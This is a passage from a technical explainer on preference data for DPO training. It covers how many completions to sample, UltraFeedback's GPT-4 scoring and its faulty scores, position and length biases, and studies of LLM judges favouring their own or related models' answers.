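| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 22.0 | 31.0 |

Drawing more completions didn't keep raising the win rate. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it was 45.2% with five draws, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The best completion improves as the number of draws grows, so the decline is probably due to the worst one.

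To find out, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt and tried rejecting completions at different points on that scale. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 draws, always using the best completion as the chosen one:

| Rejected completion | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| The worst of the 400 | 42.0 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
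| One below the mean | 48.3 |
| At the mean | 48.2 |
| One above the mean | 42.3 |
| Two above the mean | 28.4 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend using a completion two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one. The table supports a looser rule, because rejected completions anywhere from that point up to the mean give benchmark scores within a point of each other. Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of about one point for similar win rates on this benchmark, so differences that small could be noise. Results are worse when the rejected completion is either extremely bad or nearly as good as the chosen one. In the second case, the judge may also have ranked the two in the wrong order.

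As a shortcut, they also suggest taking the best of all *n* completions but rejecting the worst of only five random ones. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, but if the scores are normally distributed, it averages only 1.16 standard deviations below. The shortcut works anyway, presumably because the range of good choices is so wide.

It is less clear why the worst of hundreds of completions makes a poor rejected one. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because these pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best win rate. Their mathematical argument is weaker because it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which doesn't contain them. The worst of 400 completions may also be an oddity, such as a garbled answer or one the reward model misjudged.

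Drawing hundreds of completions per prompt brings only a modest gain for the extra computation. The best result in the last table is 3.9 points above the same study's five-draw result, but only 0.9 points above the 48.2% that Meng and colleagues reported for DPO with five draws from the same model. About five completions per prompt will be enough for most developers.

### How much quality gap sampling can buy

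A simple calculation gives a feel for how one model compares with a pool. If the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst of *n* draws is a fixed number of standard deviations:

| Number of draws | Expected gap between best and worst, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 2.85 |
| 24 | 3.90 |

The gap grows ever more slowly, so going from 8 draws to 24 adds only about as much as going from 2 to 4.

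The next step needs some invented numbers. Suppose that quality is on a five-point scale, that one model's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the models' average quality on that prompt has a standard deviation of 0.8. An answer from a randomly chosen model varies for both reasons, and the variances add:

$$\sqrt{0.5^2+0.8^2}\approx0.94$$

The expected gap between the best and worst of four completions is then 2.06 × 0.94, or about 1.94 points, if they come from four different models, and 2.06 × 0.5, or about 1.03 points, if they come from one. A single model would need about 24 completions to match the four-model gap.

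This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the draws are independent, that every model's answers vary equally, that the models' averages also follow a normal distribution, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Xiao and colleagues plotted the scores of 400 completions for each of two prompts and got roughly bell-shaped curves, but they note that scores are often skewed or clustered.

The answer depends heavily on how much the models differ. With a between-model deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.8, the pool's gap shrinks to 1.20 points, and one model matches that gap with six draws. A developer can estimate both deviations by having a few models answer a few hundred prompts several times each.

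The gap between the chosen and rejected completions also depends on which completion the developer rejects. Picking the rejected completion at random, as Zephyr does, cuts the pool's expected gap from 1.94 to 1.29 points. That is smaller than the 1.35-point gap between the best and worst of seven completions from one model.

Extra completions are expensive to score when GPT-4 is the judge. With 24 completions for each UltraFeedback prompt, GPT-4 would have to score about 1.5 million completions, six times as many as Cui and colleagues had it score.

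An experiment by Sun and colleagues fits the idea that sampling one model twice gives too little contrast. They trained Zephyr's starting model separately on two datasets with the same prompts. One used UltraFeedback's pairs, and the other used two completions per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model being trained wrote neither set. UltraFeedback's pairs raised the length-controlled win rate by 12.7 points, while Llama's pairs raised it by 5.4, even though Llama's answers were better. In a sample of prompts, GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama answer to UltraFeedback's chosen completion 59% of the time, after correcting for length.

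Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity. They measured it as the log-probability a model gives to the chosen completion minus the log-probability it gives to the rejected one. This value stayed close to zero for the Llama pairs and varied more for UltraFeedback's. The measure is rough because longer completions usually have a lower total probability, so it partly reflects length. The advantage also depended on the stage of training, and after a first round on UltraFeedback's pairs, the Llama pairs helped more.

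### What no setting supplies

Sampling can only produce answers that the model can already write. If a model has wrongly learned that a soft yolk takes ten minutes, "ten" has the highest logit, and a higher temperature just produces a wider range of guesses, one of which may be right by luck.

Sampling several solutions from one model can produce correct answers to problems that the model gets wrong with greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token. On GSM8K, Dhuliawala and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem from Llama 3 8B Instruct and took the most common answer, which was right 87.5% of the time. A single greedy answer was right 81.6% of the time.

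Whether a prompt yields a useful pair depends on how often the model gets it right. If each draw is correct with probability *q*, the chance that *n* draws include at least one right answer and at least one wrong one is:

$$1-q^n-(1-q)^n$$

With five draws, the chance of getting both right and wrong completions is 94% for a prompt the model gets right half the time, 41% for one it gets right a tenth of the time, and 10% for one it gets right 2% of the time. If the model never gets the prompt right, the chance is zero. Sampling from one model therefore gives the most useful data for prompts of medium difficulty and little for the prompts the model most needs help with.

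Easy prompts have the opposite problem. One UltraFeedback prompt asks for the capital of Guinea-Bissau. A model that has learned the answer will give Bissau in all five completions, and a judge that has to pick a winner can only compare the wording. It's better to drop such a prompt than to raise the temperature until the model answers incorrectly.

The same limit applies to ways of answering. A model that always explains a proof algebraically may never use a diagram, even over many samples. A developer can request a diagram in the system prompt, but the result will be useful only if the model can draw one well. For prompts like these, and for those the model always gets wrong, the developer needs completions from another model or from a person.

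## Scoring the completions and forming pairs

Many open recipes score completions the way UltraFeedback did. Tülu 3, for example, kept its four criteria and five-point scale.

### UltraFeedback's scoring method

"Quality" is a vague criterion, so Cui and colleagues split it into four aspects. Instruction-following means doing what the prompt asks within any limits on style or format. Truthfulness means getting the facts right and not making things up. Honesty means sounding only as sure as the answer deserves. Helpfulness means giving useful, correct information.

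Each aspect has a written standard for every score from 1 to 5. This is a paraphrase of the one for instruction-following:

| Score | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant to the prompt |
| 2 | Addresses one part of the prompt, poorly |
| 3 | Meets the goal or the restrictions but neglects the other, or attends to both with "slight deviations" |
| 4 | Nearly complete, with "minor deviations" |
| 5 | Meets every requirement |

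The standards give GPT-4 the same scale for every prompt, although distinguishing a 3 from a 4 depends partly on the difference between "slight" and "minor".

Each request contained the prompt, the standard for one aspect and all four completions, so covering four aspects for 63,967 prompts took about 256,000 requests and produced just over a million scores. GPT-4 also wrote a short rationale for each score. Cui and colleagues describe the rationale as coming before the score, which would let GPT-4 work through a completion before grading it. In their vitamin D example, however, the rating mostly comes first, and a rationale written after the score can't improve it.

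In a separate set of requests, GPT-4 read one completion at a time, wrote feedback on it as a teacher would, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Each completion therefore has two summary scores, this overall score and the mean of its four aspect scores.

### Why score the completions together?

A judge may be stricter in one request than in the next, so if it scores two completions in separate requests, the better one may be scored more strictly and lose. Scoring both in the same request applies the same strictness to each, so it doesn't affect which one wins.

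Suppose a score is the completion's true quality plus two independent, normally distributed errors: one for the judge's strictness in that request, with standard deviation *s*, and one specific to the completion, with standard deviation *e*. The variance of the error in the difference between two scores is then:

$$\text{separate requests: } 2s^2+2e^2\qquad\qquad \text{one request: } 2e^2$$

If, for illustration, *s* and *e* are both half a point, a completion that is truly one point better gets the lower score 16% of the time with separate requests and 8% with a joint one. But in a joint request, each score depends on the other completions. A mediocre answer may score well beside three bad ones, which makes scores harder to compare across prompts.

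Cui and colleagues have some evidence for their method. They trained one reward model on the mean aspect scores and another on the overall scores, then tested both on human preferences. On WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to search questions, the model trained on mean aspect scores matched the human choice 65.2% of the time, and the other model 62.0%. On three other datasets, their accuracies were within a percentage point of each other. Both models had also trained on data from those three sources, so WebGPT was the better test of what they had learned from the UltraFeedback scores.

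The WebGPT result has two possible explanations, which the experiment can't separate: the mean aspect scores came from joint requests, and they came from four specific questions instead of one general one. Errors in the overall scores may also have contributed, if the reward model trained on those scores before anyone corrected them.

### The faulty overall scores

Argilla, a data annotation company, discovered those errors while preparing UltraFeedback to train its chat model, Notus 7B. Its staff sorted the pairs by the score of the chosen completion and read the highest-scoring ones. Some poor completions had the maximum score of 10, although GPT-4's written feedback on them was highly negative. Argilla found hundreds of cases, reported the bug to UltraFeedback's developers, and narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

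Zephyr's training pairs were based on the overall scores. While the original dataset still needed fixing, Argilla formed new pairs from the mean aspect scores. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the Hugging Face team behind Zephyr ran an additional experiment to validate this approach.

About half of the new pairs had a different chosen completion. The bug can't explain most of these changes, because 2,000 faulty scores would affect at most about 3% of the prompts. The rest must come from the two scoring methods disagreeing about which completion was best, or from ties that the two versions broke differently.

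Despite this, the trained models performed about equally well. Notus used Zephyr's recipe and differed only in its preference data. It won 91.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 90.6% for Zephyr, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against 7.34. Many of the swapped completions were probably about equally good, so either was reasonable as the chosen completion. Reading the highest-scoring examples revealed the faulty scores, which would have been hard to detect from benchmarks.

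### From four scores to one pair

The soft-boiled egg example shows how aspect scores become a pair. These fictitious scores give the same means as before:

| Completion | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: six to seven minutes, then cold water | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B: about six minutes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| C: ten to twelve minutes | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
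| D: nutrients in eggs, no time given | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 |

A is again the chosen completion, and the rejected one depends on the developer's rule:

| Rule | Rejected completion | Quality gap | What the trained model can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second best | B | 0.75 | Add useful detail |
| Random lower-scored | B, C or D | 2.25 on average | Depends on the draw |
| Worst | D | 3.25 | Answer the question |

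C is probably the most useful completion to reject, because it is a believable answer with a serious mistake. Of the three rules, only the random one can select it, and it does so a third of the time. Rejecting the worst completion, D, gives the clearest label, but a capable model seldom makes D's mistake. Rejecting the second best makes the label most vulnerable to judging errors.

Olmo 3's results suggest that rejecting the worst completion is a reasonable default when each prompt has only a few. Xiao and colleagues got poor results from this rule when they rejected the worst of 400.

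A developer can also keep several pairs per prompt. One version of UltraFeedback in Argilla's *preference datasets for dpo* keeps every rejected completion, so the egg prompt would give A over B, A over C and A over D. Cui and colleagues used 340,025 of the roughly 384,000 possible pairs to train their reward model. Most of the missing pairs were presumably ties.

Their reward model also used the size of the quality gap, which DPO ignores. They subtracted a margin *m*, based on the difference between the two scores, inside the loss:

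$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

A larger margin requires the reward model to score the two completions further apart, so it has to separate A from D more widely than A from B.

Averaging can hide serious faults. A fluent answer with a bad factual error might score 5 for instruction-following, 2 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness. Its mean would be 4.00, the same as B's. A developer who cares most about accuracy could give truthfulness more weight, or refuse to choose any completion that scores below 4 on it.

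The four aspects do not include safety. In *Helpful or Safe?* (2026), other models re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with 73.0% and 74.6% of the labels, but a scorer trained on safety data agreed with only 45.2%, slightly below chance. The labels therefore favour one kind of good answer, and a developer with other priorities may need to score the completions again.

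### How often GPT-4 agrees with people

Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of completions, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from three test sets. For each pair, the students could pick either completion or call a tie, so random guessing would match a student's choice about 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with each other 56.1% of the time.

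GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote more often, 68.6% of the time. A majority vote is a steadier standard than one person's opinion because it removes some individual quirks. By this measure, GPT-4 is about as good as a single student annotator.

Some of the disagreement is about when to call a tie. In a later test on prompts from Evol-Instruct, the human majority called a tie for 17.6% of pairs, GPT-4 for 8.8%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for 1.4%. GPT-4 also did worse on reasoning tasks, including mathematics and code. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results were closer to the students' verdicts than to GPT-4's.

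Even when the judge compares two completions correctly, the one it chooses can be bad. Lambert and colleagues generated more than 66,000 preference pairs from prompts with precise constraints that a program could check. Only about 26,000 of the chosen completions satisfied their constraints, though GPT-4o may have picked the better completion in many of the other pairs.

Removing the failures raised the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, by only one point and slightly lowered the overall average. Lambert and colleagues kept the unfiltered pairs in their final mix. A chosen completion that fails can still be useful for training if the rejected one fails more badly.

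### Order and length effects

A judge may prefer a completion because of its position in the request. Cui and colleagues found an extreme case in SteamSHP, a small reward model that reads two answers together. On a set of human comparisons for helpfulness, it picked the better answer 72.0% of the time when that answer came first and 38.8% of the time when it came second. GPT-4 is a much stronger judge, so these figures don't measure its bias, but they show how much order can affect a judge's choices.

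The usual remedy for two completions is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs this way in *Peering Through Preferences* and counted a pair as a tie if the verdict flipped. Including these flips, 47.1% of the comparisons were ties.

Four completions have 24 possible orders, which is too many to try. Putting each completion in each position once takes four requests per prompt instead of one. Shuffling the completions for each prompt adds no requests. It doesn't correct individual labels, but it stops position bias from consistently favouring a generator whose answers would otherwise always come first.

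Length is harder to deal with, because a longer answer is sometimes better. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between the completions that GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred and the others. But all the completions came from one small model, Alpaca 7B, with a limit of 128 tokens, so their lengths couldn't differ by much. In Olmo 3's judged pairs, which had no such limit, the chosen completion was often hundreds of tokens longer.

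Lambert and colleagues adjusted for length during training. They modified DPO to divide the log of each ratio ρ by the number of tokens in the completion, so a long completion doesn't count for more just because it has more tokens. On UltraFeedback, the best run with this change averaged 57.3, and a run with standard DPO averaged 55.2. The comparison favours the modified version, because they tried six settings for it and only one for standard DPO. The change also can't correct a label that the judge based on length.

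### Ratings, rankings and near-ties

Instead of rating completions, a judge can compare two at a time and pick a winner. The two methods often give different results. Bansal and colleagues generated five completions per prompt with Alpaca 7B and collected both kinds of judgement. For the ratings, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored each completion separately from 1 to 7. They converted these scores into winners and ties and compared them with the direct choices:

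| Result | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner by both methods | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Tie by both methods | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Tie by one method, winner by the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the two methods disagree in about 60% of comparisons. Most of those disagreements involve a tie rather than opposite winners. Among pairs where both methods produced a winner, GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices matched only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The human annotators' choices matched 66% of the time.

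The evaluation method also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and one on rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the chosen answers directly with a reference model's, the ranking-based system improved on Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-based one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the ranking-based system gained 4.3 points and the rating-based one 5. A dataset labelled with ratings may therefore look weaker on a benchmark that uses direct comparisons, such as AlpacaEval. UltraFeedback's method falls between the two, because GPT-4 gives ratings but receives all the alternatives at once.

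Bansal and colleagues found that the two methods disagreed more when the completions were closer in quality. Near-ties are common when one model writes every completion, which makes judging errors more frequent. Suppose that the quality of the completions to a prompt has a standard deviation of *σ_q*, and that the judge's error on each completion has a standard deviation of *σ_e*. If both follow normal distributions, the chance that the judge puts two random completions in the wrong order is:

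$$P(\text{wrong order})=\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_q}\right)$$

In the illustration from the previous section, the standard deviation of quality was 0.5 points for one model and 0.94 for a pool. With a judging error of 0.5, the judge gets 25% of the single-model pairs wrong and about 16% of the pool's. The judging error would have to fall by about half for the judge to do as well on one model's completions. Drawing more completions and keeping two that are far apart also reduces mistakes.

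When two completions are almost equally good, the judge's small preference for length or bold text can decide the winner. This biases labels in the same direction across thousands of pairs, whereas random mistakes would mostly waste training. DPO initially gives these labels as much weight as any others, so it's safer to drop pairs with a very small score gap and pairs where the verdict changes with the order of the completions.

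### Checking the labels again

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used a separate reward model to check five public preference datasets: UltraFeedback, Tülu 3's preference data, ORPO, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. In the first four, the reward model gave the chosen completion the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Its scores matched the labels more often in the code dataset, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to spot.

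The reward model makes mistakes too, so the 20% to 30% disagreement isn't the share of labels that are wrong. If the labels and the reward model were equally accurate and their mistakes were independent, 75% agreement would mean that each was right about 85% of the time. Their true accuracy could be lower, since judges and reward models may share biases, such as favoring long answers. The disagreements also include near-ties, where neither completion is clearly better. In HelpSteer, many pairs had almost equal scores.

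Djuhera and colleagues then built a smaller dataset from the five. They kept pairs with well-written prompts whose chosen completion had a higher reward than the rejected one, and dropped those where the chosen completion's reward was relatively low. They compared the models trained on it with models trained on Tülu 3's data, the best of the original five:

| Preference data | Number of pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, average score | Qwen2.5 7B, average score |
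|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3's data | About 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Filtered mix | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| Filtered mix with selected pairs added | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The first filter brought only a small improvement, and it lowered scores on code and on following precise instructions because it had removed too many of the pairs that taught those skills. Most of the gain came after the team added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs and 3,000 pairs on reasoning and requests for information. Checking labels is useful, but a filter also changes the mix of tasks, so a developer should count the pairs that remain in each category.

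### Choosing a judge in 2026

Tülu 3's test of five judges on the same completions is still the best comparison available. The trained models differed more on two individual benchmarks than on average:

| Judge | Average score | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
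| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

The top averages are too close to rank the judges. In an earlier stage of Tülu 3's training, changing only the random seed moved an 8B model's average by up to 0.3 points. The 0.7-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B is more likely to be real. Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap per request and fast at processing large batches.

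These judges are now old, but a newer or stronger judge doesn't guarantee better labels. Olmo 3's developers found that GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1. A sensible way to choose a judge is to have several candidates label the same few thousand completions, train a small model on each set of labels, and compare the results.

Open-weight judges have become more attractive since Tülu 3. A developer can store the weights and rerun the same judge years later, which is no longer possible with the original GPT-4. A small reward model takes less compute to run, but its standard of quality is fixed by its training. A general model can follow a new written standard, so it is the better choice when the developer wants to change what counts as a good answer.

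Commercial providers have commonly restricted customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. Scores and rationales are also output, so these terms can apply even if the provider's model wrote none of the completions. Open-weight models can also carry conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows developers to train other models on its output, but any such model they distribute must have a name beginning with "Llama". Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such condition. Because terms change, a developer should save the version in force when the judge labelled the data.

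## How a judge favours its own and related models

GPT-4 wrote and scored completions for UltraFeedback, and GPT-4.1 did the same for Olmo 3. If a judge scores its own completions too highly, the trained model learns to write like the judge for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Bias or a correct verdict?

A judge that picks its own completion may simply be right. GPT-4 was one of the strongest models in UltraFeedback's pool, so a fair judge would have picked its completions often too. Self-preference is only the extra credit that quality doesn't explain. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write this as an addition to the Bradley–Terry model:

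$$P(\text{judge picks its own completion})=\sigma(\delta+b)$$

Here δ is how much better the judge's own completion really is, and *b* is the bonus for being its own. A fair judge has *b* = 0. Both are on the scale of Bradley–Terry scores, not in points on a five-point rubric. A bonus of 0.4 has these effects:

| True lead of the judge's own completion | A fair judge picks it | A judge with *b* = 0.4 picks it |
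|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 17% |
| −1 | 27% | 35% |
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 92% |

The bonus distorts judgements most when the completions are about equally good. Counting how often a judge picks its own completions isn't enough to establish bias, because a high count can come from a large δ or a large *b*.

The MT-Bench paper of 2023 made an early attempt to test whether judges favour their own answers, by comparing each judge's verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, and the data were limited, so the paper drew no firm conclusion.

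### Controlling for quality

Human scores are the most direct control. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts. Human annotators and the same nine models then scored all the answers. The researchers fitted a regression to the models' scores, which in simplified form is:

$$\text{judge's score}=\text{leniency}+\beta\times\text{human score}+\text{self bonus}+\text{family bonus}$$

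The regression includes a leniency term so that a judge's generosity to every model isn't counted as bias towards itself. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave themselves a positive bonus, while Llama 3 8B marked itself down. The bonuses were around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bonus of that size could change which of two strong models came out ahead. Other tastes can show up as self-preference in the regression, for example if a judge likes some feature of its own writing that people don't care about. Adjusting for length left the results almost unchanged.

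Human scores are expensive, so Chen, Wang and colleagues used the combined verdict of three other strong models as their reference. Qwen2.5 72B slightly underrated its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's, giving itself a win rate of 52.3% when the reference judges gave it 54.5%. Without the reference, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself, because Llama gave it only 50.0%. Small judges did much worse, with Qwen2.5 0.5B giving itself a win rate 41.7 points above the reference, compared with 2.1 points for the 14B version. The reference is also imperfect, since it matched human verdicts on only 74 of 100 pairs.

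Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 judges on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, where answers can be checked. They looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one was right. On mathematics, when Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. When its own answer was wrong, it still picked it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because a strong model is seldom wrong, so the second case is rare.

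Even the 86% may not be self-preference, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be bad at grading other models' solutions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping the judge's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question. On 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of beating a right one. It gave other models' wrong answers about a 43% chance, so only the 19-point difference counts as self-preference.

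Over 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of the self-preference found by earlier methods to poor judging of this kind. The figure varies widely between judges. Some supported the other model's wrong answer more than their own. This counts as a reduction of more than 100%, so in the average it offsets judges with a real bias. About half of the retested biases remained statistically significant.

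Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, kept only pairs of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of cases. In pairs without its own answer, it picked a given answer both times in 43.4% of cases. This difference of 30.7 points was the largest of any model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was the lowest, at −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured those of others.

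Subtracting the second figure doesn't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, though Yang and colleagues say it does. That figure counts every pair of outside answers in both directions, so it is just half the share of pairs in which the judge kept its verdict when the order changed. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself.

The evidence conflicts on whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka and Takahashi, 2024) found significant self-preference in GPT-4. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o rated its own answers to a set of hard prompts 38% lower than other judges did.

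| Judge | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Human votes, in the MT-Bench paper | Own win rate about 10% higher |
| GPT-4 | Human verdicts (Wataoka and Takahashi) | Significant self-preference |
| GPT-4o | Human scores (Spiliopoulou and colleagues) | Small positive bonus |
| GPT-4o | Other judges' ratings (Zhang and colleagues) | Own answers rated 38% lower |
| GPT-4 | Other models' inferior news summaries (Roytburg and colleagues) | 18 to 23 points less support for its own |

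The last result rests on only 59 summaries from one news dataset and 104 from another. GPT-4's bonus seems to depend on the task and on what researchers compare it with, so a developer can't look up a value of *b* and apply it to a new dataset.

### Why would a judge favour its own text?

One possible explanation for self-preference is that judges recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, fine-tuned models to change how well they could tell their own summaries from others. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with this ability. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary tests on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with their matched answers, neither model favoured itself, so in those two cases there may have been no self-preference for recognition to explain.

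Wataoka and Takahashi propose that judges favour familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Judges gave low-perplexity text higher marks than people did, regardless of who wrote it. On this view, a judge favours its own text only because that text usually has very low perplexity for that judge.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi model families. No judge scored its own answers, but some of the answers it scored came from another model in its family. Judges assigned a typical token a probability of about 50% in text from their own family and 25% in text from another. They also favoured same-family answers. Adjusting for how probable the text was cut that advantage by 61%, but the remaining effect was still significant. This is a correlation, because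 a judge could favour a style for some other reason and also find it probable.

Changing the text gives stronger evidence. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same lively style. Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Training two models on the same data also reduced self-preference in both.

These results are consistent with the judge favouring answers that share its style and with it favouring text to which it assigns high probability. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a model's style consists largely of wording to which it assigns high probability. Neither requires the judge to identify which model wrote the answer.

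Telling the judge who wrote an answer has an effect separate from that of the answer's style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style altogether by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On each criterion, at least 81% of those two judges' ratings fell on two neighbouring scores.

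They then labelled each selection as the judge's own or as another model's, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own had an average rating of about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. Compared with unlabelled ratings, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them.

A list of story elements is very different from an ordinary completion, but keeping model names out of the judge's request is easy, so developers should do it. They should also look for completions in which a model names itself or its maker, since the name could act as a label.

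### Favour towards related models

A judge may give its own family's answers more support because they are better, not only because it is biased. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16.0 points more support than it gave other families' answers, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.4 points less. Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst, so these gaps alone don't show that the Qwen judge was more biased.

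The researchers corrected for this by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. They compared the support a family's answers got from their own judge with the support they got from the other three:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
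| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

(The Llama difference comes from unrounded figures.) On the pairs with human labels, adjusting for those labels didn't reduce the effect.

Other studies find family bias, though not in every family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found that models judging image captions favour each other's captions within some families. They suspect that shared components and training data cause this.

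A model can also become related to a judge by training on its output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *Preference Leakage*, after the resulting bias. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model, a "student", on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

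Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, as a percentage of that average. For two equally good students, a score of 23.6% would mean that each wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is.

These are the scores for Mistral 7B students in the comparison between GPT-4o and Gemini:

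| How the judge is related to the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote them, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

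The leakage score was close to zero in the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Where leakage did occur, the judges didn't seem to recognise their own students' answers. They identified them with accuracy around or below chance, even though a small trained classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82.4% of the time. This is evidence against recognition being the only cause of favouritism.

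The DPO result is the closest to preference training. Each judge picked the better of two sampled answers, and the student learned from those choices. The result suggests that a trained model can pick up a judge's preferences from labels alone, though much less than from imitating the judge's answers. The evidence is limited to one small model, with scores of 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on the other. Some of the effect is also expected, since a model trained on one judge's choices should produce answers that judge prefers.

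Li and colleagues didn't test whether the student would show the same favouritism if it became a judge. They also didn't compare models trained with and without the judge's own completions in the pool, a comparison that would show how much self-preference harms the finished model. For now, the clearest consequence is for evaluation. Benchmark gains like Zephyr's and Olmo 3's would be easier to trust with a grader from an unrelated model family, because the judge that labelled each model's training data also graded the model.

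### How many UltraFeedback labels could be affected?

A uniform draw of four models from UltraFeedback's 17 includes GPT-4 for 4/17, or 23.5%, of prompts. The chance that it includes at least one of the two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, is:

$$1-\binom{15}{4}\Big/\binom{17}{4}=1-\frac{1365}{2380}\approx42.6\%$$

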